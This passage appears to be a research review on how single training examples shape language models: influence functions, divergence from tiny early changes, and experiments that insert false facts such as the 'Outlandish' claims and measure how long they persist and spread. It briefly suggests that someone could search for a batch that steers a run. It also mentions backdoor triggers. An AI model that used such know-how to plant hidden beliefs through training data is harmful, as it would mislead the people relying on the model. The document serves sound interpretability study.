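Each example's embedding depends only on later ones, so a program can compute the embeddings backwards from the last training step without retraining the model. Wang and colleagues did this for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that they trained on 1% of the Pile, a large public text collection. They saved a compressed gradient for each example during training, then calculated how much each batch influenced the final model's loss on held-out text from the Pile.

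Influence was very high for batches from about the first 2,000 steps, less than 4% of the run. It then stayed low for a long stretch and rose gradually for batches closer to the end. At the start of training, gradients are large and the loss falls fast. Later gradients are much smaller, so the curvature built from them is also small, and later steps cannot completely cancel the early changes. Batches from the middle of the run have gradients about as large as those near the end, but many more steps follow them.

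The influence curve rises at the end partly because the researchers divided each batch's influence by its learning rate, which followed a decreasing cosine schedule after the first 2,000 steps. Multiplying by the learning rate again would give the effect of actually removing a batch, and would lower the end of the curve relative to the middle. In OLMo 2, the measured effects already included the learning rate, and early and late documents had about the same effect by the end of training. The experiments also differ because the Pythia scores are for general held-out text, while the OLMo 2 effects are for the inserted documents themselves.

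Wang and colleagues tested whether their result was useful in practice by choosing better training batches at different times. Doing so only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement they got from doing it throughout. This supports the idea that the middle of training matters less, but only for thousands of batches together, not for one example. The pattern also appeared when they trained GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, from scratch, but when they continued training a finished GPT-2 on the Pile, influence did not rise at the end.

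They also looked at individual passages in a GPT-2 model trained for three passes over the same Wikipedia articles. After the first pass, the training example with the most influence on a passage about a military video game was a different passage, about the history of a war. After the second and third passes, it was the passage's own copy in the training data. So within a single pass, a related text could have more influence than an identical one if it appeared at a better point in training.

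### Influence that changes sign

Retention is a natural measure for an effect that shrinks towards zero. But in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that one example's influence on another can also peak late or change from helpful to harmful, because networks learn in stages.

The researchers trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. It learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Training on the dog improved its answers about the sparrow at the first stage, since both are animals, but worsened them while the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. Influence peaked when the network began to learn a new distinction. Retraining without the dog gave similar curves. The researchers also removed examples for only short periods, and the effect was largest when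 the removal coincided with the predicted peak.

They report similar sudden changes in language models for tokens with a structural role, such as delimiters, at known stages of development. These results came from estimates of influence at each checkpoint, whereas the retraining was done in the toy network, which saw the same few objects repeatedly. Still, an effect of zero at one checkpoint may only mean that the influence is changing from positive to negative. This can happen in the product formula because q depends on the weights being tested, so the same displacement can improve predictions on a text at one checkpoint and worsen them at another.

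### Why classical influence functions ignore order

Most research on training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to an output, has used an older formula from statistics, the influence function:

influence ≈ q · H⁻¹ g

The formula evaluates all three terms at the final weights, and H is now the Hessian of the loss on the whole training set. It estimates how far the lowest point of the training loss would move if one example counted slightly less. That point depends on which examples are in the data set but not on their order, so two identical pages get the same score even if the model trained on one at the start and the other at the end.

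Wang and colleagues show how the two formulas are related. If the learning rate η, the weights and the curvature are constant throughout training, an example seen k steps before the end has an effect proportional to η(1 − ηλ)ᵏ in a direction with curvature λ. Over a long run, the sum of this expression over every possible k is 1/λ, the inverse Hessian in that direction. The influence function is therefore an average over all the positions the example could have had. With ηλ = 0.001, only 0.7% of an example's effect is left after 5,000 steps, but the influence function gives that example the same score as one from the last step.

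Neural network training also rarely reaches a minimum of the loss, and the loss rarely has only one minimum. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) points out that when a network has not finished learning, retraining it without an example also improves its fit to all the other data, and treats this improvement as a nuisance. On this view, disagreement with retraining does not always count against influence functions. This objection is weaker for a matched twin, because both runs get the same amount of training and the general improvement largely cancels out.

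Influence functions can still be useful for finding relevant examples. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without all the sentences containing a certain grammatical construction or fact, to confirm that the models had learned it from those sentences. The examples with the highest influence scores were relevant on average, but did not always contain the construction or fact. Because the two models saw their data in independent orders, the comparison does not show when a sentence had its effect.

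Measuring a typical effect by retraining, to check the scores, takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test with a small GPT-2 model and only 1,024 training sequences. Removing 50 of the sequences one at a time, with 50 random seeds each, took 2,550 runs, including the controls.

### Where the approximation fails

The product formula takes the order of training into account, but it assumes that the gap between the runs stays small and that training uses plain SGD. Wang and colleagues checked it by retraining small networks on handwritten digits. For a network with two convolutional layers, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.82 when they removed an example from the last of ten passes through the data, and 0.68 when they removed it from all ten. (A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order is exactly right, and 0 is what chance would give.) The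 curve for Pythia-410M had no such check, and that model was trained with AdamW, not SGD.

AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, so removing an example changes the updates for some time after the step that used it. AdamW also divides the first average by the square root of the second, so the size of an update is not proportional to the gradient. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version of the formula that tracks these averages. They tested both versions by removing examples from individual steps of AdamW runs and retraining.

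| Model and training data | Learning rate | Correlation, AdamW version | Correlation, SGD version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier, digits | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Small image classifier, digits | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

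The AdamW version is better throughout, but both get worse as the learning rate rises. Larger steps make the straight-line approximation less accurate, and the errors build up over the remaining steps, so predictions are also worse for examples from early in a run. The SGD version's scores for the two language models are a reason to be cautious about the Pythia-410M curve, although averaging over whole batches may remove some of the error.

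Theory gives no firm limit on how large the error can become. Hara and colleagues proved a bound for networks, but it grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues derived a bound that does not grow with the length of the run, but it assumes that curvature declines steadily during training and that longer runs use a lower maximum learning rate.

Schioppa and colleagues tested how well classical scores and similar ones predict changes in loss as training continues. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they slightly reduced the weight of one training example, continued training on the same batches in the same order, and compared the actual changes in loss with the predicted ones. For BERT, a language model they were fine-tuning to classify film reviews, the predictions were good for a few steps and then quickly became no better than chance. For an image classifier,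 the predictions started worse and declined steadily.

The researchers call this "fading of influence", although it is a decline in the prediction's accuracy. The runs moved further apart in weight space as training went on, so the example still made a difference, but not the predicted one. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) also finds that predictions get worse with further training, especially those based only on gradients. It averages over several random continuations of training, which helps separate an example's consistent effect from run-to-run variation.

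In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) solve part of the problem by computing the exact derivative of a model's output with respect to the weight of each training example, through every step of training and including Adam's averages. When they removed a random 1% of the data and retrained, their predicted losses correlated with the actual losses at 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model with two billion parameters. On the language model, older methods did no better than chance. For each test text, the calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. It also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smoothly varying effects. Ilyas and Engstrom's simplest way to achieve this is to leave the first few hundred steps out of the analysis, but these are among the steps that Wang and colleagues consider most influential.

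An exact derivative is still a straight-line prediction, and it can fail over a long run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied the method to language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over stretches of 100 steps in a 152-million-parameter model, the correlation with retraining was between 0.86 and 0.99. Comparing gradients at one checkpoint, which ignores the later steps, gave a correlation near zero, so the later steps mattered even over such short stretches. For a full run of 30,518 steps in an 86-million-parameter model, the calculation failed because the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with every step backward through training. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵² over the whole run, and almost half of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Capping the growth gave usable numbers, but their correlation with retraining was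 only about 0.2, which is close to chance with so few retrained models.

This growth is the opposite of the steady shrinking in the two-direction example. Under the straight-line approximation, some tiny changes early in the run would have had enormous effects by the end. Real effects cannot keep growing at that rate, so the approximation must become inaccurate before the end of the run.

The same experiments also suggest that a particular example's importance is specific to one training run. When the researchers changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the new ranking of individual blocks of text barely correlated with the earlier one (at most 0.09). Patterns across kinds of data did carry over, and worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were always over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

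## Changing a network by one batch and training on

The exploding derivatives in the arithmetic models suggest that a tiny change early in training can lead to a quite different trained network. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by making such changes to image classifiers and language models and then continuing to train them. Changing a single weight near the start of training was enough to produce a different final network.

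### Two copies and one disturbance

The researchers train a network normally up to a chosen step and make two copies. They slightly change the weights of one copy, then train both to the end on the same batches in the same order. They make the hardware compute deterministically and confirm that the copies finish identical when neither is changed. Any difference at the end therefore comes from the change and from how training affected it.

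In some runs, the researchers disturb one copy of the network with the gradient of one extra batch of training data. This amounts to giving that copy an additional training step, except that the researchers set the step's length as a fraction of the size of the network's initial weights. In other runs, they use random noise unrelated to any data. The extra batches are ordinary, so the experiment tests what any batch can do, not just an outlier.

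The simplest way to compare the final networks is the straight-line distance between their weights, although swapped neurons alone can make it large.

Another measure, the loss barrier, comes from mixing the two networks. If their weights are θ and θ′, then αθ + (1 − α)θ′ is a network on the straight line between them, and α = 0.5 is the midpoint. The barrier is the largest value, over all α between 0 and 1, of

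ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − [αℓ(θ) + (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)]

where ℓ is the training loss. Suppose both networks have a loss of 0.13, and the loss between them peaks at 1.53. The barrier is then 1.4. When there is no barrier, the two networks are said to share a loss basin, a region of weight space in which the loss stays low along the straight line from one network to another. A high barrier means that they lie in different basins, like two valleys with a ridge between them. The valleys can be equally deep, so a barrier does not mean that either network is worse.

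Kwok and colleagues also compare internal representations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. They feed the same 1,000 inputs to both networks, note which inputs each network represents as similar, and express the mismatch between the two patterns of similarity as an angle. An angle of 0 means the patterns match perfectly, and π/2 means they are unrelated.

### The early unstable phase

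Most of the experiments used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Training took up to 25,000 steps. An extra batch at the start of training sent the copies into different basins, even though it moved the weights by only 0.01% of their initial size. Disturbing just one weight out of about a million, which is less than the noise that hardware usually introduces, still produced a barrier.

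Kwok and colleagues found much lower barriers when they applied the same disturbances 0.5% of the way through training, after roughly 125 steps. Beyond the halfway point, only disturbances of about 10% of the initial weights had any effect on the barrier. A falling learning rate cannot explain the early gain in stability, because the learning rate was still rising then.

Differences in neuron order do not seem to cause the barriers. The barriers remained after the researchers reordered the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as they could. Their method could have missed a better ordering, but the copies' internal representations also differed more when the barrier was higher, which suggests that the copies compute different things.

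In ResNet-20, neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially, and the growth curves for small and large disturbances were nearly indistinguishable. This growth did not follow the linear formula for one example's effect, under which a gap can grow exponentially, in proportion to its initial size.

How long the unstable phase lasts depends on the network and the test. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), which introduced the method of splitting a run into copies, trained the copies on different batches after the split. The copies ended in the same basin if the split came after 3% of training for ResNet-20, or after 20% for ResNet-50, a larger classifier trained on ImageNet photos. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated this kind of experiment and also measured curvature. For some later splits,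 the curvature still rose between the copies although the loss no longer did, so two networks with no loss barrier between them are not necessarily equivalent.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed the last binary digit of one weight in a CIFAR-10 classifier before training. After three passes through the data, the two versions had accuracies of 41.3% and 30.9%, but by the end of training they had 90.1% and 90.0%. Over many runs, this one-digit change produced roughly as much variation in performance as a new random initialization. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, replicated the finding but reports that it depends on how long training lasts.

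Language models may also be sensitive to small changes well after the start of pretraining. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 77-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps and disturbed its weights by 10⁻⁵ at various points. After 200 more steps, a disturbance at step 2,000 had changed the model's top choice of next token in 35.7% of cases but had barely changed the loss. It also changed 28 of the model's answers to 200 questions about everyday physics, though accuracy stayed at exactly 56%. A disturbance at step 4,000 changed none of those answers. The most sensitive checkpoint fell between steps 1,500 and 3,500, depending on the random seed.

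Most of the changed predictions were near-ties, where a small shift in probability can put another token first. The effect was also much smaller in OLMo 2 1B, where about 2.3% of top choices changed. Across ten checkpoints of the small model, the learning rate alone correlated at 0.98 with how far the copies' updates had separated after 200 steps. A high learning rate in the middle of a run could therefore keep a model sensitive well beyond its first few hundred steps.

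### Pretrained networks and fine-tuning

Pretrained networks are usually far more stable, by orders of magnitude in some of Kwok and colleagues' experiments. They trained a ResNet-50 on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it on the other. The table gives results for disturbances at the first step of fine-tuning.

| Size of disturbance | Distance, CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | Barrier | Distance, CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | Barrier |
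|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 39.4 | 0.00 | 68.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.1% | 39.5 | 0.00 | 68.1 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 40.4 | 0.00 | 70.7 | 0.01 |

The copies moved well apart in weight space, but almost no barrier formed between them. A disturbance a thousand times larger added only about 3 or 4% to the final distance. Once the copies differ, training seems to move them roughly the same distance apart whatever the cause, so very little can be inferred from that distance about what the extra batch contained.

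More pretraining does not always bring more stability. For language models, the researchers fine-tuned replications of BERT (MultiBERT) from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. The five fine-tuning tasks included deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). Earlier disturbances during fine-tuning led to higher barriers from every checkpoint. On QNLI and RTE, the barriers were highest for the checkpoint with the most pretraining.

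Kwok and colleagues speculate that the longest-trained model had overfitted its pretraining data and become brittle. It still reached the best accuracy on QNLI after fine-tuning, at 91% compared with 84% for the earliest checkpoint, so an unstable checkpoint can still fine-tune well. The ranking of checkpoints is tentative because the averages come from only two runs per setting.

The pattern also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a predecessor of OLMo 2, on school mathematics problems, starting from pretraining checkpoints at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. Later checkpoints tended to produce higher barriers, as did earlier and larger disturbances. One batch early in fine-tuning can therefore affect which basin a language model ends up in, even after trillions of tokens of pretraining.

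### Divergence without direction

It would be easy to conclude from all this that every early batch has a permanent influence. In one sense it does, since without the batch the final network would have been a different one. But the batch's content may have nothing to do with how the two networks differ. At the start of training, random noise separated the copies as reliably as a real gradient. If a page about sailing sends a model into another basin, the model need not know more about boats or mention them more often. (Later in training, batch gradients did cause higher barriers than random noise of the same size, so the direction of the change begins to matter, although this still does not show that the final behaviour reflects the batch's subject.)

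The persistence measure τ, the difference between a run and its twin, includes both kinds of effect. For one pair of runs with random seed s, we can write it as

τₛ = b + nₛ

where b is the average difference over all seeds and nₛ is whatever is peculiar to that pair. Directed influence is b, the part that recurs whenever a model trains on the example. Undirected divergence is nₛ, which may favour one answer under one seed and another answer under the next. A single pair of runs gives only the sum.

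Suppose a batch raises the rate of some behaviour by an average of 0.1 percentage points, while the difference between twins has a standard deviation of 5 points. It would take about 10,000 pairs of runs to reduce the standard error to 0.05 points, half the size of the effect. The OLMo 2 experiment needed only one pair because it averaged over thousands of documents. Averaging helps because divergence makes some documents more likely and others less likely, while training on a document tends to make it more likely.

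Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that noise from initialization and batch composition is often larger than the influence of one training example on one prediction. In rare cases, a training example did have a consistent influence on a prediction.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the whole spread of outcomes across training runs with and without an example, which can reveal effects that an average misses. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

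Training can also remove most of a starting condition's effect on accuracy without making different runs arrive at the same network. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the scale of the initial weights in CIFAR-10 classifiers. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, larger initial weights consistently led to worse results, and average test accuracy ranged over 26.5 percentage points. With Adam, the range was only 4.3 points. Yet in Kwok and colleagues' experiments on the same data, Adam made copies of a network diverge more easily than SGD did.

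### Rare inputs

Undirected divergence may still have serious consequences. Two basins can have the same loss on ordinary data yet contain networks that behave differently on inputs that are rare in that data. If one batch determines which of those basins the network ends up in, it has changed the model's behaviour in a way that might matter.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) provides good evidence that this kind of difference exists. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on examples where the models had to recognise, for instance, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

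*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) connected these differences to loss basins. The models from that project formed two clusters, with low loss barriers within each cluster and high ones between them. Models in one cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the other used syntax. Models trained to recognise paraphrases also formed clusters, which behaved differently on sentences with rearranged words. With further fine-tuning, models near the edge of a cluster sometimes drifted towards the other, but those near the centre became more firmly separated from it, so more training of the same kind would not reliably remove the difference.

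Image classifiers vary more on unfamiliar inputs too. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their accuracy varied, excluding noise from the limited test set. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points for ordinary photographs and 0.257 for sketches of the same kinds of objects.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, pretrained with different seeds. The models grew sharply apart between steps 256 and 2,000, and the larger ones then slowly became more alike. Their predictions of frequent words converged, but their predictions of rare words ended up further apart than before training.

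These experiments varied the seed, which changes the order of all the data and some or all of the initial weights, so they do not show that one batch decided which strategy a model learned. Kwok and colleagues isolated one batch and found barriers in fine-tuned BERT models, but they did not test those models on unusual sentences. Together the results make it plausible that a single early batch could change which strategy a model learns.

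Even if one batch determines which strategy a model learns, the batch's content need not favour that strategy. With another random seed, the same batch might push the model toward a different one. Someone able to replay a training run exactly could perhaps search for a batch that produces the result they want. But when a change smaller than hardware noise is enough to alter the outcome, that batch would probably not work in any other run.

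## False facts inserted during fine-tuning

The butterfly experiments don't show whether a network retains any of a batch's content. One way to test this is to train a model on a claim so odd that no other text would teach it, then check later whether the model still predicts it. Sun, Miller and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), using a small set of false facts called Outlandish, which includes the claim that mammals arrived from Uranus 79 million years ago on a space toilet.

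### Ten presentations and ten thousand steps

Most of the experiments used an 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a Google language model that is several generations old. The researchers fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, in batches of two examples. They inserted a false fact by replacing one of the two examples with it. Outlandish had five such facts. Each had at least 200 wordings and four to six keywords, such as "Uranus" and "toilet", in places where sensible text would not have them.

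The test checked whether the model, given the text up to a keyword, ranked that keyword as the most likely next token. Before training, it never did. A model is very unlikely to learn from Alpaca that mammals come from Uranus, so the untrained model is a reasonable substitute for a twin here.

After seeing a fact 200 times, the model still predicted its keywords 10,000 steps after the last presentation. With 50 presentations, or even 10, recall fell quickly and then levelled off, and the model still predicted some of the keywords after more than 10,000 steps. When a fact appeared once every 1,200 batches, the model eventually predicted all the keywords, so some effect of each presentation must have lasted until the next. PaLM models from 128 million to 24 billion parameters also showed long retention, as did Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google.

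The model remembered the surprising facts longer than mundane or jumbled versions of them. The mundane versions used the same keywords in reasonable sentences, such as one about a spaceship with a single toilet, and the jumbled versions put most of the words in random order. Sun and colleagues concluded that memory lasts longest at a "sweet spot" between the ordinary and the random, but five similarly absurd facts are weak evidence for a general rule.

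The levelling off may also be partly due to how retention is measured. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about fictional but realistic subjects into the pretraining of the original OLMo. They tracked the likelihood of key phrases and found that retention fell by about the same amount each time the number of further steps grew tenfold, so a model would lose as much between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as between steps 100 and 1,000. On an ordinary time axis, this curve eventually looks almost flat, especially if the measure is the share of four to six keywords that a model gets right. Chang and colleagues extended their curves to estimate when the gain would disappear completely.

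Ten identical copies of a passage raised the likelihoods more than ten paraphrases did, but the effect of the copies faded faster, and the two effects were about equal by the end of the 2,000-step experiment.

### Keywords in unrelated answers

A new fact can also affect answers to unrelated questions. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a larger Outlandish set of 1,320 texts. Each text contains one of 12 keywords (colours, places, jobs or foods), and the 110 texts for each keyword range from true statements to scrambled words. The researchers ran a separate experiment for each text, making it one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches.

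One text claimed that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also tended to give vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The researchers call this priming, a term from psychology, and measure it as

priming score = average of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

where P is the probability of the keyword before or after training, and the average is over prompts on the same theme, such as other questions about colour. Prompts on other themes showed a much weaker effect.

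Of eight properties of the texts, the best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave the keyword in the text before training. Training usually caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and caused little when it was higher. The same threshold appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. The definition of the priming score doesn't explain the pattern, because all 110 texts for a keyword share the same test prompts and therefore the same starting probabilities on those prompts.

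The researchers say they do not yet understand the mechanism behind priming. One natural explanation is that a surprising word requires a larger change to the weights. This fits the results for PaLM 2, where priming increased as the model learned the text better, but not those for Llama and Gemma, where it did not.

Priming takes very little data. The relationship between priming and keyword probability appeared after only three presentations of a text, 20 batches apart, and also held with 50 batches between presentations. However, the researchers tested the models when the insertions ended, so they measured how far a new fact spreads but not how long the spread lasts.

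Two methods reduced this priming. The first is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising. For example, a text claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion can first describe them as a bright red-orange. For the texts that caused the most priming, this kind of rewriting reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original claim. Simply rewording the text or spelling out the claim's consequences helped less.

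In the second method, the researchers trained a model on a text, then undid the largest 8% of the changes to its weights. Priming fell by a median of 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama, while the models largely kept their memory of the text. PaLM 2 still predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Undoing only the largest 4% of the changes had little effect. Nobody has explained why the method works.

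### Erasing a fact with sparse updates

In 2024, Sun and colleagues did almost the reverse to erase false facts. Every 500 steps, they compared the weights with those from 500 steps earlier, kept the largest 15% of the changes and undid the rest. At the end, they did the same for the total change over fine-tuning. The model's accuracy on the false keywords fell almost to zero, whether the fact had appeared in one batch out of 800 or one out of 25.

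This seems to conflict with the follow-up, in which keeping only the largest 15% of changes preserved both the memory and the priming. The results probably differ because the inserted text made up a different share of the training in each experiment. In the erasure experiment, a fact appeared in at most 20 of every 500 batches, so ordinary examples probably caused most of the large changes, and the method discarded the fact's smaller ones. In the follow-up, the text was in every batch and would have caused many of the largest changes. When the 2024 researchers looked at the changes from a false fact alone, the memory survived the loss of the smallest 90% but not of the largest 20%, so there too it depended on the largest changes.

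Erasure "largely spared" performance on the main task, measured as average accuracy on held-out examples from the fine-tuning data. That average could hide the loss of anything the model rarely needs. The method selects changes by size, without information about which facts are false, so it would presumably also erase a correct fact that appears once in 800 batches.

### Facts taught one after another

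The Alpaca examples that followed the Outlandish facts had little to do with them. O'Neill and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the later training data were other invented facts. They taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twenty facts, one after another. Most of the facts conflict with common knowledge, like a metal that melts when cooled. Each fact had its own short training run with a batch size of one. In each run, the researchers trained a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, and merged it into the model before starting the next fact.

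The experiment compared training on repeated statements, which gave the same sentence over and over in two formats, with training on varied examples, which included rewordings, questions and answers, and consequences of the fact. After training on all twenty facts, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. For a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

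The researchers taught the model one fact, then ten others, and varied the two parts separately to find out whether the earlier or the later data made the difference. The table shows how many questions about the first fact the model still answered correctly.

| How the model learned the first fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
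| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention by an average of 37.6 percentage points. Using them for the first fact made no clear difference (−2.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −9.2 to 4.1). How long a fact lasted therefore depended on what the model learned next and hardly at all on how it had learned that fact. A surprising fact can disappear from a model's answers within 240 steps, which is how long it took to train the ten later facts at 24 steps each.

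Chen and Geng (2024) found in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* that their models forgot small facts during later stages of fine-tuning, and that mixing in generic pretraining text, or even random sequences of words, greatly reduced this forgetting.

O'Neill and colleagues point out that repeated statements changed the weights more in total than varied examples did, so the varied examples may have protected earlier facts partly by changing the weights less. Teaching the model twenty facts with varied examples also lowered its score on a mixed test of mathematics, general knowledge and following formats from 81.0% to 62.3%.

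### Facts that are hidden but not erased

In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. Yet the statement of that fact had kept a median of 69% of the log-likelihood it gained when the model learned it. Of the model's 327 wrong answers, 225 contained details from a fact it had learned later, so the newer facts may have interfered with the older one. The 69% is measured relative to the original model, however, rather than to an otherwise identical model trained only on the other facts. Training on many invented statements may make all such statements somewhat more likely, in which case the retention specific to that fact is less than 69%.

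This may explain part of the difference from Outlandish, where facts lasted for thousands of steps. In the Outlandish test, the model was given most of the false paragraph and had to predict only the next word, which is closer to measuring the statement's likelihood than to asking a question about it.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism by which fine-tuning could hide facts without erasing them. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it only on new people. The new people's details, such as home towns and employers, came from a pool of answers that one group of the old biographies never used. The model's recall of that group collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined.

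Their simplified model represents the subject of each fact by a vector

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

where μ is common to all facts, e is specific to one, and α sets how much they share. Training on new facts shifts the internal representations of all old facts in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. The shift favours the new answers, so the old ones lose out, although the differences between the old facts remain largely intact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift starts to interfere with those too, and training partly reverses it. Smaller changes, specific to each fact, build up in the meantime and cause the slow decline at the end.

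In OLMo 2 1B, recall of facts from pretraining also collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were arbitrary. Recall did not recover when the new facts were about real products, whose names give some hint of the manufacturer, because the common shift remained useful for predicting the answers. In both cases, removing the single strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix brought back most of the lost facts. The model had already learned these facts well, so it isn't certain that the same would happen with a false fact that appeared only a few times in training.

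### Mislabelled and rare images

Research on image classifiers appears to contradict the idea that surprising examples last longest. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni et al., 2018) recorded a "forgetting event" whenever a network classified a training image correctly at one presentation and wrongly at the next. Networks never forgot 31.3% of the images in CIFAR-10 after learning them, compared with 91.7% in MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits. When the researchers gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 images a random wrong label, the network forgot those images most often, and every one that it learned had at least one forgetting event.

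The network in this experiment saw every image again on each pass through the data, so the count does not show how long it remembers an example after last seeing it. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) tested that more directly in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*. They trained a network on half of a data set until it classified every example in that half as labelled, then continued training on the other half and recorded when it permanently stopped giving each example from the first half its label.

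The networks forgot wrong labels quickly. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, forgetting time separated mislabelled from correctly labelled images with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The number of forgetting events scored only 0.58, possibly because networks learn mislabelled images late and have less time to forget them. BERT also quickly forgot wrong labels on film reviews, and the first examples it forgot included "Lacks depth" with a positive label.

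In synthetic data, the network forgot rare but correct examples slowly. It did not forget complex examples, which are hard to learn but have many similar examples in the second half, so later training can reinforce them. With real photographs, however, the rarity of an image type had little to do with how soon the network forgot it. The network may also forget nothing if the learning rate in the second stage is very low, or almost everything if it is very high.

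Maini and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain the difference between mislabelled and rare examples. Each new training example changes the score of an old one according to how many features they share. A horse labelled "airplane" shares features with every correctly labelled horse in the second half of the data, and each of those horses pushes the mislabelled one's score towards the right answer. A rare image shares almost no features with later examples, so its score only drifts at random. With unlimited further training the classifier forgets both, but it forgets the mislabelled one much sooner.

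### Surprise and later contradiction

An example can be surprising because it conflicts with what a model has already learned or with what it will learn next. The mislabelled horse conflicts with both. The claim about mammals and Uranus conflicts with pretraining, but few of the Alpaca examples that followed would have been about where mammals come from. Relative to that later data, the false fact was more like a rare image than a mislabelled one.

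Sun and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They measured the cosine similarity between the weight changes caused by a false fact and those caused by ordinary fine-tuning, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. It was 0.003, compared with 0.88 between the changes from two successive blocks of ten presentations of the same fact. Because ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights in a nearly unrelated direction, it should do little to remove the false fact's effect.

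A model may still be unable to use an earlier fact even when the adapters for successive facts overlap little. O'Neill and colleagues added a penalty that reduced this overlap from an already low 0.0076 to 0.0029. Accuracy on earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, which is no clear improvement.

The same reasoning can explain why the mundane texts faded, since they have more in common with ordinary later data. It doesn't explain why the jumbled texts faded too, since they resemble almost nothing and should have lasted. In OLMo 2, such texts even seemed to have a larger effect than normal documents. Perhaps a model can use the meaning of a coherent false claim to predict the keyword, but in a jumbled text it can rely only on an arbitrary sequence of words, which small changes to the weights can disrupt.

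If false claims fade because later data contradict them, a claim should last when those data rarely mention its subject, just as they rarely contain a backdoor's trigger phrase, and fade when they often state the opposite. A good test would be to insert one false fact and vary how many later examples contradict it. Sun and colleagues varied the fine-tuning task but not the number of contradicting examples.

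### Small batches and repeated doses

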